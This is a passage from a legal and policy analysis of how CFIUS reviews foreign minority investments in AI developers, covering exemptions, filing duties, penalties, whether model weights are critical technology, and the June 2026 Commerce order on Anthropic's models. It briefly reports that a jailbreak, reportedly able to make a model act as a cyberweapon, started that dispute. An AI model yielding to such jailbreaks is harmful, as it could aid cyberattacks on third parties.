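| 4% | A board observer | Covered investment |
| 5% | Bare notice that a prototype is complete | No technical access |
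| 7% | No rights beyond the shares, in a passive open-market purchase | Not a covered investment |
| 7% | Right to terminate significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Vetoes, including over dismissing senior executives | Control |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, with standard protections | No control |
| 20% | A binding promise of passivity, with two standard protections | No control |

No ownership threshold could produce these results, because the two 7 percent stakes have opposite outcomes and the investors with control own less than the two largest investors, which don't have control. The 13 percent example shows only that the investor lacks control. If the company were a TID US business, the board seat would still make the stake a covered investment.

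The smallest stake in the rule is an indirect interest of 0.12 percent. It arises when a foreign company that is not exempt owns 3 percent of an exempt foreign investor, which buys 4 percent of a TID US business, and the deal gives both of them the business's technical information. The purchase is a covered investment because of the non-exempt company, even though it indirectly holds only 3 percent of 4 percent. A 10 percent threshold would be more than 80 times the size of this stake and would not cover it.

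Some commenters wanted to exempt investments below a minimum value or in companies with little annual revenue. The Treasury Department refused, saying that CFIUS considers the size of an investment along with the other facts of each case. A revenue exemption could have been a serious loophole for AI, since a new laboratory may have valuable research long before it has customers.

The rules still use percentages. A foreign investor with 10 percent or less of the votes still lacks control if it is purely passive, but it no longer counts as passive if it has any of the access, rights or involvement listed for covered investments. The 25 percent figure in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* helps determine who must file, not what CFIUS may review. A large enough block of votes can amount to control without any special rights, because the definition of control includes a "dominant minority".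 The rule sets no percentage for this. A 30 percent holder may win most votes in a company with thousands of small shareholders but none in a company with one 60 percent owner.

Under the access test, a foreign fund with neither control nor any of the listed rights could own 20 percent of a TID US business, more than any investor in the table except one, without making a covered investment. Congress allowed this deliberately, to let passive money in. But a holder of that size may have influence without a contractual right. If the company will soon need another round of funding, its managers have a reason to keep the fund happy. The rule covers such a stake only if CFIUS recognizes that influence as control or involvement.

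### Rights that arrive later

An investor could buy shares with no special rights and ask for a board seat a year later. If a change in an existing investor's rights could bring control or any of the listed access, rights or involvement, the rule treats the change as a transaction that CFIUS can review, even if the investor buys no more shares.

FindLaw reproduces two examples in which CFIUS can review a change in a foreign company's rights even though its stake stays at 10 percent. In the first, the company owns part of a US business without controlling it, and the business later lets it appoint the chief executive and the chief technical officer. In the second, the company owns part of a TID US business and has none of the listed rights, but the business later enlarges its board and gives the company the right to appoint a director. (The Treasury Department's 2020 text mistakenly gives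 this right to the business itself.)

CFIUS's approval of a covered investment extends only to the rights that the parties told it about. Suppose CFIUS clears a foreign company's purchase of 4 percent with a board observer, and a year later the company buys another 5 percent. The second purchase is a covered investment if it brings a right to appoint a director, but not if it brings no new rights, even though the stake has more than doubled. By contrast, once CFIUS has cleared a foreign company's direct acquisition of control through a 40 percent stake, the company can normally buy the other 60 percent without a new review.

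For an AI developer, the rule's treatment of changes in an existing investor's rights may be as important as its treatment of new shares. Investors and developers often have a continuing relationship, and an investor that starts with only the published accounts may later be offered a technical briefing, a place on a committee or early access to an unreleased model. A veto that applied only to share purchases would miss all of these. Extending it to every change in rights would cover them, but someone at the company would have to notice each change and recognize that it needed consent, which an engineer adding an investor's employee to a shared folder may not do.

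If the Commerce Department lists an emerging technology after an investor has signed a binding agreement, the listing does not make that investment a covered one. Under this approach, a foreign investor that secured regular briefings from a developer before the developer's technology was listed could keep its stake and briefings without review, but a new right granted after the listing could still give CFIUS jurisdiction.

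### Deals built to avoid review

The last safeguard covers any other transaction, agreement or arrangement with a structure "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the law. In both of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreign company owned by a foreign national sends money to an American citizen who has informally agreed to act for the company. The American buys all the shares of a US business in one example, and in the other buys a minority stake in a business that holds sensitive personal data and gets a say in decisions about releasing that data. CFIUS can review both purchases even though the buyer is American.

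These cases are easy because the American's only role is to hide the real buyer. A contract that avoids equity is harder to judge. Suppose the foreign chip company that wants 1 percent of an AI developer and monthly briefings gets a memo from its lawyers warning that CFIUS could review the purchase, so it gives up the shares and pays a fee for the briefings instead. If CFIUS obtained the memo, it would have a good argument that the parties chose this structure to evade review. But if the company had proposed a consulting contract from the start, it could point to an ordinary commercial purpose, and CFIUS would have trouble proving that it had a different one.

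## Who is exempt, and who must file before closing?

Without exemptions, the access test would bring many harmless deals before CFIUS. It would apply equally to a Canadian pension fund that sends an observer to a chip start-up's board meetings and a Chinese state fund that wants the start-up's designs. The regulations therefore exempt some investors and let most others decide whether to file.

### Investors from allied countries

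An "excepted investor" can hold a minority stake along with a board seat or access to technical briefings and stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, as long as it doesn't gain control. To qualify, it needs close ties to countries on a short list. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States* lists Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which have had this status since February 2020, and New Zealand, which was added in January 2022. The list doesn't include Japan, France or Germany. It also leaves out the British Overseas Territories, so a fund's base in the Cayman Islands doesn't count as a tie to the United Kingdom.

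CFIUS chose the first three excepted countries, Australia, Canada and Britain, because they share intelligence with the United States and have defense industries closely linked to its own, according to the Treasury Department's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations*. Akin Gump's *CFIUS Formally Determines United Kingdom and New Zealand Will Remain Foreign Excepted* explains that a country also needs a robust system for screening foreign investment. Britain was only starting to use its new screening powers when CFIUS approved the Australian and Canadian systems in 2022. The Treasury Department (2023) announced that Britain and New Zealand had also met the standard.

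A company does not qualify just because its headquarters are in London. Section 800.219 of the regulations applies these tests to the company and to each of its parents:

- Its place of incorporation and its principal place of business must be in the United States or a listed country.
- At least 75 percent of its directors, and 75 percent of its board observers, must be nationals of those countries and of no others.
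- Any foreign investor that holds 10 percent or more of it must also come from a listed country.
- Investors from the United States and the listed countries must together own most of it. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.233* gives the minimum as a majority if its shares trade mainly on an exchange in one of those countries, and 80 percent otherwise.

A Chinese company could thus own 9 percent of a listed British investor, and the investor could still be exempt. But if the British investor's deal also gave the Chinese company an AI developer's technical information, CFIUS could review the Chinese company's indirect stake, as in the 0.12 percent example.

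Some commenters wanted allied investors to be exempt from the control test as well. The Treasury Department refused, because Congress had told it to limit only the new power over minority stakes.

The exemption tests cover who owns and runs the investor, but not how well it protects what it learns. This is a weakness for model weights, because a friendly investor with poor security could lose them to an unfriendly government. Export controls might still limit what the developer could send, but CFIUS would have no say.

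### Foreign money in American funds

Many investors reach start-ups through a fund. A general partner manages the fund, and limited partners supply most of the money. Large limited partners often get a seat on an advisory committee, which could look like a way to gain access to every company the fund invests in.

eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* deals with that seat. A foreign limited partner that sits on a fund's advisory board or committee does not thereby make a covered investment if all of these are true:

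- A general partner or equivalent manages the fund exclusively.
- That manager is not a foreign person.
- The committee cannot control the fund's investment decisions, or the manager's decisions about companies the fund has invested in.
- The foreign investor cannot control the fund in any other way. For example, it cannot choose the manager, dismiss it or set its pay on its own.
- The committee seat does not give the foreign investor material nonpublic technical information.
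- The investment does not bring the foreign investor any of the access, rights or involvement that would make a direct stake a covered investment.

In the rule's example, a foreign limited partner sits on an advisory board that offers industry expertise to an American-managed fund, which owns part of a TID US business. The limited partner sees none of the business's technical information, has no rights connected with the business's board and takes no part in the business's decisions, so the partner's indirect investment is not covered. Such advisory boards often vote to waive a fund manager's conflict of interest, and CFIUS treats such a waiver as control only in extraordinary circumstances.

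None of the conditions limits how much of the fund's money can come from abroad. A foreign investor could supply 80 percent of an American fund that owns a tenth of an AI developer, provided the manager made the decisions alone and did not share technical papers with the investor. The developer would have trouble checking this, and might never find out if the manager forwarded a briefing on training methods to the investor.

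CFIUS treats loans much like convertible notes. It normally considers a loan only when a default is likely enough that the lender may end up with control, or with shares and the listed rights.

### When the parties have to file

Parties to most covered investments do not have to report the deal. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing in two situations, and both apply to takeovers as well as minority stakes.

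One depends on export controls. If the company makes or develops a critical technology, the parties must file when it would need US government authorization to export that technology to the investor. Nobody has to be planning an export. A foreign investor that wants only a board observer, and never asks for a technical paper, may still have to file because of where it is based. The Treasury Department introduced this test in September 2020 in place of the old list of industries, as the Federal Register records. (Two of the examples in eCFR still rely on the old list.)

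The parties must also check who owns the investor. In an eCFR example, a company buys an American manufacturer that needs no license to export its product to the company's home country. The parties must still file because 25 percent of the company's voting shares belong to a national of a country for which the manufacturer would need a license. Most exceptions that would let the manufacturer export without a license don't remove the duty to file, though a few do, including one for certain encryption products.

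In the other situation, the parties must file if the investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. The four allied states are exempt. This test covers infrastructure and personal data companies as well as critical technology companies, and it applies only to stakes that CFIUS has power to review.

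Both tests treat funds leniently. If a general partner runs the investor, an outside owner counts only if it holds a large enough stake in the general partner. A LexBlog post explains this rule for the export test. A sovereign wealth fund could therefore provide nearly all of a private fund's money as a limited partner and still not count as a government owner.

CFIUS can often review a deal even when the parties don't have to file. In the hypothetical cases below, the company makes a critical technology and no investor gets control.

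| Investor and deal | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Excepted Canadian investor buys 4% with a board observer | No | No |
| German company buys 4% with a board observer; no license needed for Germany | Yes | No |
| The same German deal, but Germany needs a license | Yes | Yes |
| Company wholly owned by a non-allied state buys 24% with a board seat; no license needed | Yes | No |
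| The same state-owned company buys 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Private foreign fund buys 20% with no special rights | No | No |

Under FIRRMA, therefore, the investor's access or rights determine whether CFIUS can review a minority stake, and percentages help determine whether the parties must report it. But the export test sets no minimum stake in the American company, so a foreign chip company that bought 1 percent of an AI developer and got monthly briefings would have to file if exporting the developer's technology to that investor required a license.

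Parties must be able to work out before closing whether they have to file. Export classifications, unlike share counts, are poorly suited to this, especially for a new technology. In July 2026 CFIUS opened an online portal for questions before filing, which the Treasury Department's *Treasury Unveils Redesigned CFIUS Website* presents as a way to engage with the committee early. But the portal's terms rule out advisory opinions on whether a filing is mandatory, as Steptoe's *New CFIUS Website Provides Tangible Guidance and Promises Enhanced Pre-Filing Consultation* points out.

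### From filing to clearance

The parties can submit a short declaration or a full notice, even when filing is mandatory. A declaration is free, and CFIUS has 30 days to assess it, according to its *Filing guidance*. CFIUS may then clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review itself or tell the parties it cannot reach a conclusion. It cleared 70 percent of deals at this stage from 2022 through 2024. A notice takes longer and may require a fee. CFIUS has 45 days to review it and can spend another 45 on an investigation. It may clear the deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the president.

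A notice must include complete copies of every side agreement related to the deal. This is important for an access test because a right to technical briefings may appear only in a side agreement. CFIUS also often asks for pitch decks and a history of the parties' discussions, though the regulations don't require them.

Parties that must file at least 30 days before closing can close sooner if CFIUS finishes its work or says that it can't reach a conclusion. As written, the section requires them to wait but not to get approval. CFIUS can still suspend a deal during its review, and the president can block it. The U.S. Steel charter is stricter because an act it lists is void unless the government has consented.

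Once CFIUS clears a deal, the parties have a safe harbor: CFIUS will normally not reopen the deal they disclosed. They get no safe harbor if CFIUS says it cannot reach a conclusion on a declaration. CFIUS can also withdraw the safe harbor after certain violations and start a new review.

The safe harbor is the main reason to file voluntarily. An investor about to put $500 million into a developer may gladly wait a few months to be sure that the government won't later order it to sell. But the safe harbor mostly attracts investors that expect approval. An investor that wants to copy a developer's methods may prefer to take the briefings without filing and hope that CFIUS doesn't notice, since its engineers would keep what they had learned even if it were forced to sell two years later.

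### Deals nobody reported

CFIUS looks for deals that the parties have not reported. If it thinks a deal may be within its jurisdiction and may raise security concerns, it can ask the parties for information. If their answers support its suspicions, it can request a full notice. It can do so even after the deal has closed.

The Treasury Department's amendments in the Federal Register (2024) strengthened this power from December 26, 2024. Previously, CFIUS could ask only for facts that would show whether it had jurisdiction. Now it can also ask about the security risk and whether the parties should have filed. It can question outsiders, such as banks, underwriters and service providers, and issue subpoenas when appropriate. One commenter objected that companies would have to answer questions about deals that CFIUS had no power to review. The Treasury Department replied that CFIUS would request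 a filing only after deciding that it had jurisdiction, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because CFIUS asks its questions before making that decision.

Under the same amendments, a party that misses a mandatory filing risks a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The fixed amount was previously $250,000. The Treasury Department argued that some deals are too small for their value to work as a cap. This is especially true of deals that give the investor access to information. An investor might pay $300,000 for a small stake in a young laboratory and learn something worth far more, yet the maximum penalty under the old rule would have been $300,000.

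The maximum penalty for a material misstatement or omission also rose from $250,000 to $5 million per violation. In 2024 CFIUS fined one party $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, for five misstatements that included forged documents and signatures. The same conduct could now draw a fine of up to $25 million.

The maximum penalty for breaking a security agreement made since the amendments took effect is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, and the value of the violator's interest in the company, either at the time of the deal or at the time of the violation. With AI companies, the value at the time of the violation could be by far the largest. An investor whose $10 million stake had grown to $500 million by then could face a penalty of up to $500 million.

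CFIUS has not yet shown how severely it will punish a missed filing. None of the nine penalties it lists since 2018 is for failing to file. The largest was $60 million, against T-Mobile for violating a security agreement. In at least one case of a late mandatory filing, the government sent only a letter recording the violation, because it was a first offense that had done no harm and was unlikely to do any.

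### A fast track for known investors

In February 2025 President Trump called for a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury Department began a pilot that May with some of the investors that file most often. They answer a long questionnaire in advance, so CFIUS already knows who they are when they file a deal. CFIUS says that neither the pilot nor the planned Known Investor Program will change its jurisdiction or the statutory process, and joining will not guarantee approval.

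The Treasury Department's request for comments (Federal Register, 2026) lists fifteen draft eligibility criteria. An investor would need to have submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within twelve months. It could not join if the government of an adversary country, such as China or Russia, owned more than 10 percent of it or had the right to appoint one of its directors. The same limits would apply to owners on several US government blacklists. For other owners from adversary countries, the limit would be 25 percent.

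A drafter who wants either a percentage or a right to trigger the veto could borrow this structure. Under it, a 2 percent owner with a board appointment disqualifies the investor, and so does an 11 percent owner without one. The criteria apply to the investor's own shareholders, though, not to the stake it plans to buy.

CFIUS would ask how an investor's board representatives share a company's information with their colleagues after a deal closes, whether the investor has access to the intellectual property and systems of the companies it owns, and how often it has used its vetoes in the past five years. The answers would help CFIUS judge the investor's habits, which a single deal's contracts may not reveal.

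The law firm Pillsbury expects the program to benefit mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk. Even a harmless first-time investor would get no help. Some allied investors may also fall short of three filings, because their exemption means they rarely need to report a minority stake. The Treasury Department does not appear to have published any rule text for the program by early December 2026, so the criteria may still change before the launch, which Fitzgerald reported is expected in 2027.

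## Would a frontier developer's models count as protected technology?

As of December 2026, a frontier developer's models probably would not count as critical technology. A technology is critical for CFIUS only if it falls into one of six categories, and the only export control entry for AI model weights disappeared on November 19, 2026. Many developers are probably still TID US businesses for other reasons, such as the health data their chatbots collect. At those companies, a board seat is enough for CFIUS to review a foreign investor's stake, but access to the weights may not be.

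### The entry for model weights

The categories in eCFR's *Critical technologies* include items on the Commerce Control List that the Commerce Department controls for certain reasons, such as national security, missile technology or regional stability. The list covers civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. A separate category covers emerging and foundational technologies that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed alongside FIRRMA.

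In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added certain model weights to the list as entry 4E091. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in the Federal Register, applied the entry to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders bill. Exporters would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed against granting one, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the entry excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download.

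BIS has since described the rule's worldwide license requirement as a regional stability control, and a listed item controlled for regional stability counts as a critical technology. Together, the two rules imply that any US developer with a closed model above the threshold became a TID US business in January 2025.

That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore it. Many lawyers thought the rule was no longer in effect, and a blog essay on the June 2026 order to Anthropic, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce,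 Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement had only stopped enforcement, and that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it.

Commerce finished removing entry 4E091 in November 2026 with an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the text could still change.

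The 22 months in between may matter for old deals, because CFIUS's definition depends on whether an item is on the list, not on whether the government enforces the listing. If a foreign investor without an exemption bought 2 percent of such a developer in March 2026 and got a board observer, it arguably made a covered investment, even if the listing was the only reason the developer was a TID US business. The parties may also have had to file, since exporting the weights to any country required a license. CFIUS would struggle to justify a fine for ignoring a rule the government had publicly said it would not enforce, but it could still ask about the deal.

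The November rule also tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The government now restricts the hardware for training a frontier model but has no list entry for the finished model. CFIUS's definition likewise treats a company that designs advanced AI chips as working on a critical technology, but not one that only buys the chips to train models.

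### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce has restricted AI models once without using the list. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

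The dispute began with a reported jailbreak, a way around the restrictions on what a model will do. The report reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a model work as a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

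Commerce relaxed the order for some users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and ended it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear why officials had changed their minds.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often sent them to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

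The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation on exports that might end up in military intelligence work. CFIUS's definition has no category for controls based on who will use an item and for what. The other was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). Section 4817 is the codified form of section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which CFIUS's definition names. The two models may therefore have been critical technologies for the 18 days that the order lasted.

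The wording somewhat supports this reading. The definition covers emerging technologies "controlled under section 1758" and does not require Commerce to publish the control or apply it to a whole industry. Commerce cited that section as authority for its letter. If the models became critical technologies, a foreign investor that agreed that month to buy shares in Anthropic and receive a board seat would have had to file, because exporting the models to any country required a license.

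But Commerce may not have used the section properly. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology, in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. If the law does require the process first, Commerce never validly identified the models, and CFIUS's definition did not change. If Kessler is right because interim controls can skip the process, Commerce could widen CFIUS's jurisdiction with a private letter.

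That would be a strange result, because investors can't see the list they would have to check, and a missed filing can cost them the value of the deal. So the letter probably left the definition alone, though no court appears to have decided the point. Either way, the letter named only two products of one company and didn't affect comparable models from OpenAI or Google, and it has no effect now that Commerce has ended it.

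Commerce could act more openly next time. Mayer Brown suggests that it could define the models of concern by their technical features and put them in 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. The category dates from 2012, and IBM's Christopher Padilla recommended it to the Senate in 2018. If Commerce controlled the models for reasons of regional stability, as it did with model weights in 2025, they would become critical technologies, and every developer could read the entry.

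### Other reasons a developer may qualify

A developer can be a TID US business even if its models aren't on any list. The most common reason is probably the personal data it holds. The Treasury Department's definition includes identifiable data on a person's health, signs of financial distress and location, and usually applies once a company has collected such data on more than a million people in a year. People ask chatbots about their symptoms and their debts, and the developer often stores the conversations under a named account. The definition doesn't require the data to be sorted or labeled, which weakens any argument that the developer holds ordinary conversations and not health records. The developer of a popular chatbot would therefore probably be a TID US business.

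Encryption software is a less certain case. Commerce controls much of it for national security reasons, so a developer that writes its own to protect model weights or customers' data may be developing a critical technology. A developer that only installs standard encryption software probably isn't, by analogy with the manufacturer that only checks whether a listed component fits its product. Mass-market encryption software generally falls under a lighter control that doesn't make it a critical technology.

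Some developers would qualify because of what else they make. A developer that designs advanced chips for its own data centers would be working on a listed technology, and one that adapts a model for a weapon may be producing a defense article, which is also a critical technology. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX*, Senators Warren and Kim describe billions of dollars in military and intelligence contracts and estimate that SpaceX carried out 83 percent of all spacecraft launches in 2024. Rockets are subject to strict export controls, so SpaceX is almost certainly a TID US business, and a foreign investor's seat on its board would be reviewable even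 if Grok itself were not a critical technology.

The infrastructure category probably matters less, because the list covers assets such as large pipelines, and a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may own nothing on the list.

A young laboratory might meet none of these tests. If it has no customers, buys its chips and uses standard encryption, CFIUS could review a foreign investment in it only if the investor might gain control. A foreign investor could otherwise get a board seat, the model weights and a weekly briefing from the chief scientist without making a covered investment. The laboratory may also need money badly enough to offer them.

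### Two investors in the same developer

Suppose two foreign funds each buy 4 percent of a developer that qualifies only because of its users' health data. One sends an observer to board meetings. The other has no position connected with the board but gets a copy of an unreleased model's weights.

CFIUS can review the first fund's stake. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Key Questions Answered* (2025) treats a board or observer seat at any TID US business as sufficient, and the rule applies even if the board never discusses health data. CFIUS may be unable to review the second fund's stake, because technical information counts only if it concerns a critical technology or listed infrastructure. A right to be consulted about the weights wouldn't change this, because at this company only decisions about personal data count.

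The observer's fund would probably not have to file. Its stake is too small to meet the test for government-backed investors, and the export test still applies only to companies that make or develop a critical technology, as Kirkland & Ellis (2026) noted in September.

CFIUS could still review the second fund's stake if the deal gave the fund control, or if the fund had given up a board seat to evade review.

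### What counts as technical information

The table applies the rule to eight things an investor might want. It assumes that the developer is a TID US business because of personal data and works on no other critical technology. The last column assumes that Commerce has restored the 2025 entry and that the developer's model is above the threshold. All the results are inferences from the rule's text.

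| What the investor sees | Today | If Commerce listed weights again |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Not covered | Covered |
| Training code | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Data mixtures | Not covered | Doubtful |
| Unpublished research results | Not covered | Doubtful |
| Safety test results | Mostly not covered | Doubtful |
| Answers from an unreleased model | Mostly not covered | Probably not covered |
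| Cluster security plans | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Revenue figures | Not covered | Not covered |

Most of the doubts come from the requirement that the information be "necessary" to design, develop, test or make the technology. The 2025 entry defined the listed weights by the amount of computing used to train them, regardless of how good the model was. A team with enough chips could use published methods to train a mediocre model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would still be on the list. On a strict reading, hardly any of a leading developer's secrets are necessary to make a listed model.

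On a looser reading, information is necessary if nobody could make this developer's model without it. CFIUS would presumably prefer this reading, and the Treasury Department's remark that information needed for reverse engineering may qualify gives it some support. The department's example about a pipeline's source code doesn't support it, because the standard for infrastructure doesn't use the word "necessary".

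Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. They fit the CFIUS definition slightly less well, since it covers information used to make a critical technology and the weights are the finished product. But copying a model is a way of making it, and an exact copy requires the weights, so CFIUS would have little trouble applying the definition if the weights were on an export control list. While they remain unlisted, CFIUS would have to show that they are necessary to make something else that is listed, such as a tool for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown points out that the June letter named no controlled item for which Anthropic's models were necessary. A model may be very useful to someone building such a tool, but it isn't necessary if another model or a skilled programmer could do the same work.

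**Training code.** If Commerce listed model weights again, the code that produced them would probably count as protected technology. The code fails the strict test because a competent rival could write its own. But it contains many decisions about how to keep a long training run stable, and reproducing the developer's model without them would be very hard. Without a listing, the rule does not cover even the complete code.

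A **data mixture** sets how much of the training data comes from each source, such as web pages, books and computer code. It may take months of experiments to find, even if it fits on one page. Another mixture would also produce a listed model, perhaps a worse one, so whether the mixture counts as protected technology depends on which reading of "necessary" CFIUS adopts. The stake could also be a covered investment today if the mixture includes users' conversations and the investor has a right to be consulted on it, because the investor would then take part in a decision about the use of sensitive personal data. Merely seeing the mixture would not be enough.

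**Unpublished research results.** Successful results can be as hard to call "necessary" as a list of failed experiments. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to get the same performance with a tenth of the computing. A rival using that method could match a listed model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so its own model would not be listed. The method might be the laboratory's most valuable secret, but developers could still make a listed model without it.

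**Safety test results.** A test score reveals little about how to build a model, but the full records may contain working attack code or laboratory methods that the model produced at testers' request. Rozenshtein notes that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes some of a model's answers. A test record containing the missing step for making a listed toxin or cyberattack tool could therefore be covered today, even though the weights that produced it are not. Records of successful jailbreaks are probably not covered, because nobody needs a jailbreak to build the model. If weights were listed, the developer's private tests might count as necessary to "test" them, but a rival could usually write its own tests.

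An investor might get early access to an unreleased model over the internet without receiving a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this kind of access doesn't release the underlying technology, because a user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the June order in court, partly by arguing that it exceeded Commerce's powers.

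Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival collects many answers from a model to train its own. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet export rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version in the United States as an export. These arguments concern export law, and CFIUS could reach its own view. But an investor who asks a few questions learns far less than one who can collect millions of answers, so a charter could reasonably limit how many answers an investor may collect.

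**Cluster security plans.** The security plans for a cluster, the linked computers that train or run a model, show who can reach the weights, which systems hold them and what would set off an alarm. A thief might value the plans more than the training code, but they are not necessary to develop or make the model, so listing the weights would probably not bring the plans within the rule. The plans would clearly count only if the cluster were listed infrastructure, because that part of the definition includes security weaknesses. If the weights were listed, a right to be consulted on the plans could still make the stake a covered investment, though it is unclear whether decisions on the "release" of a technology include decisions on how to guard it.

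**Revenue figures.** Financial information stays outside the rule whatever Commerce lists, provided nobody attaches technical papers to the accounts.

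## What has happened since access became a trigger?

The access test has not overwhelmed CFIUS with filings. For 2025, CFIUS counted 140 declarations and 207 notices of deals within its jurisdiction, or 347 filings in all. It counted 237 notices in 2017, the last full year before FIRRMA, and total filings peaked at 440 in 2022. Padilla's warning of thousands of cases was mainly about the clause on technology transfers, which Congress dropped, so these figures don't refute him. But they suggest that an agency can cope with a trigger that has no minimum stake, at least if it applies only to foreign investors and certain kinds of company.

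### The filing record

The totals overstate the number of separate deals. Parties withdrew 61 of the notices from 2025 and refiled in 51 of those cases, 37 of them before the year ended. CFIUS also asked for a full notice after 36 declarations, and a deal with both filings counts twice.

The public figures don't show how many of these deals CFIUS could review only because of the access test. CFIUS sorts filings by country, industry and outcome, but doesn't separate takeovers from covered investments. Even the 51 declarations that the parties described as mandatory could be either. As a result, nobody outside the government can work out how often a board seat, a technical briefing or a right to be consulted brought a deal before the committee, or which of the three matters most. They also can't identify AI developers, because the industry codes have no category for them.

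The table compares the two most recent years. The 2024 figures for unreported deals come from Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and those for site visits and penalties from Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Deals cleared on a declaration | 91 | 92 |
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to a full investigation | 116 | 114 |
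| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Formal inquiries into unreported deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested after an inquiry | 12 | 9 |
| Site visits to check security agreements | 79 | 40 |
| Penalties disclosed | 5 | 0 |

From October 1 to November 12, 2025, a government shutdown left most agencies without funding and stopped the clock on every CFIUS case. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the shutdown probably contributed to the fall in inquiries and the rise in withdrawals. If the same agencies had held a veto over an AI developer's investors, the shutdown could have delayed a funding round by six weeks.

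CFIUS adopted security measures for 25 of the notices from 2025, about 12 percent. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Some limit the technical information that a company may share with its investor, or restrict communication between the two. Others require the government's approval before the investor's ownership or rights increase, which is close to the veto that a special share would create. But this requirement applies only to companies whose investors CFIUS has already examined and found risky.

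The committee issued two formal findings in 2025 that parties had missed a mandatory filing, and was still investigating other cases that parties had self-reported. It disclosed no penalties for the year, though Pillsbury cautions that this doesn't prove there were none.

In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible unreported deals, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. The share of inquiries that led to a request was 13 percent in 2022, 21 percent in 2023, 16 percent in 2024 and about 15 percent in 2025. Most of the deals may have been harmless or outside its jurisdiction, but CFIUS may also be missing the deals that matter most under an access test. Its sources include tips, news reports, intelligence and commercial databases. A database may record that a foreign fund joined a $40 million round, but it is much less likely to record that the fund's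 engineers get a monthly briefing.

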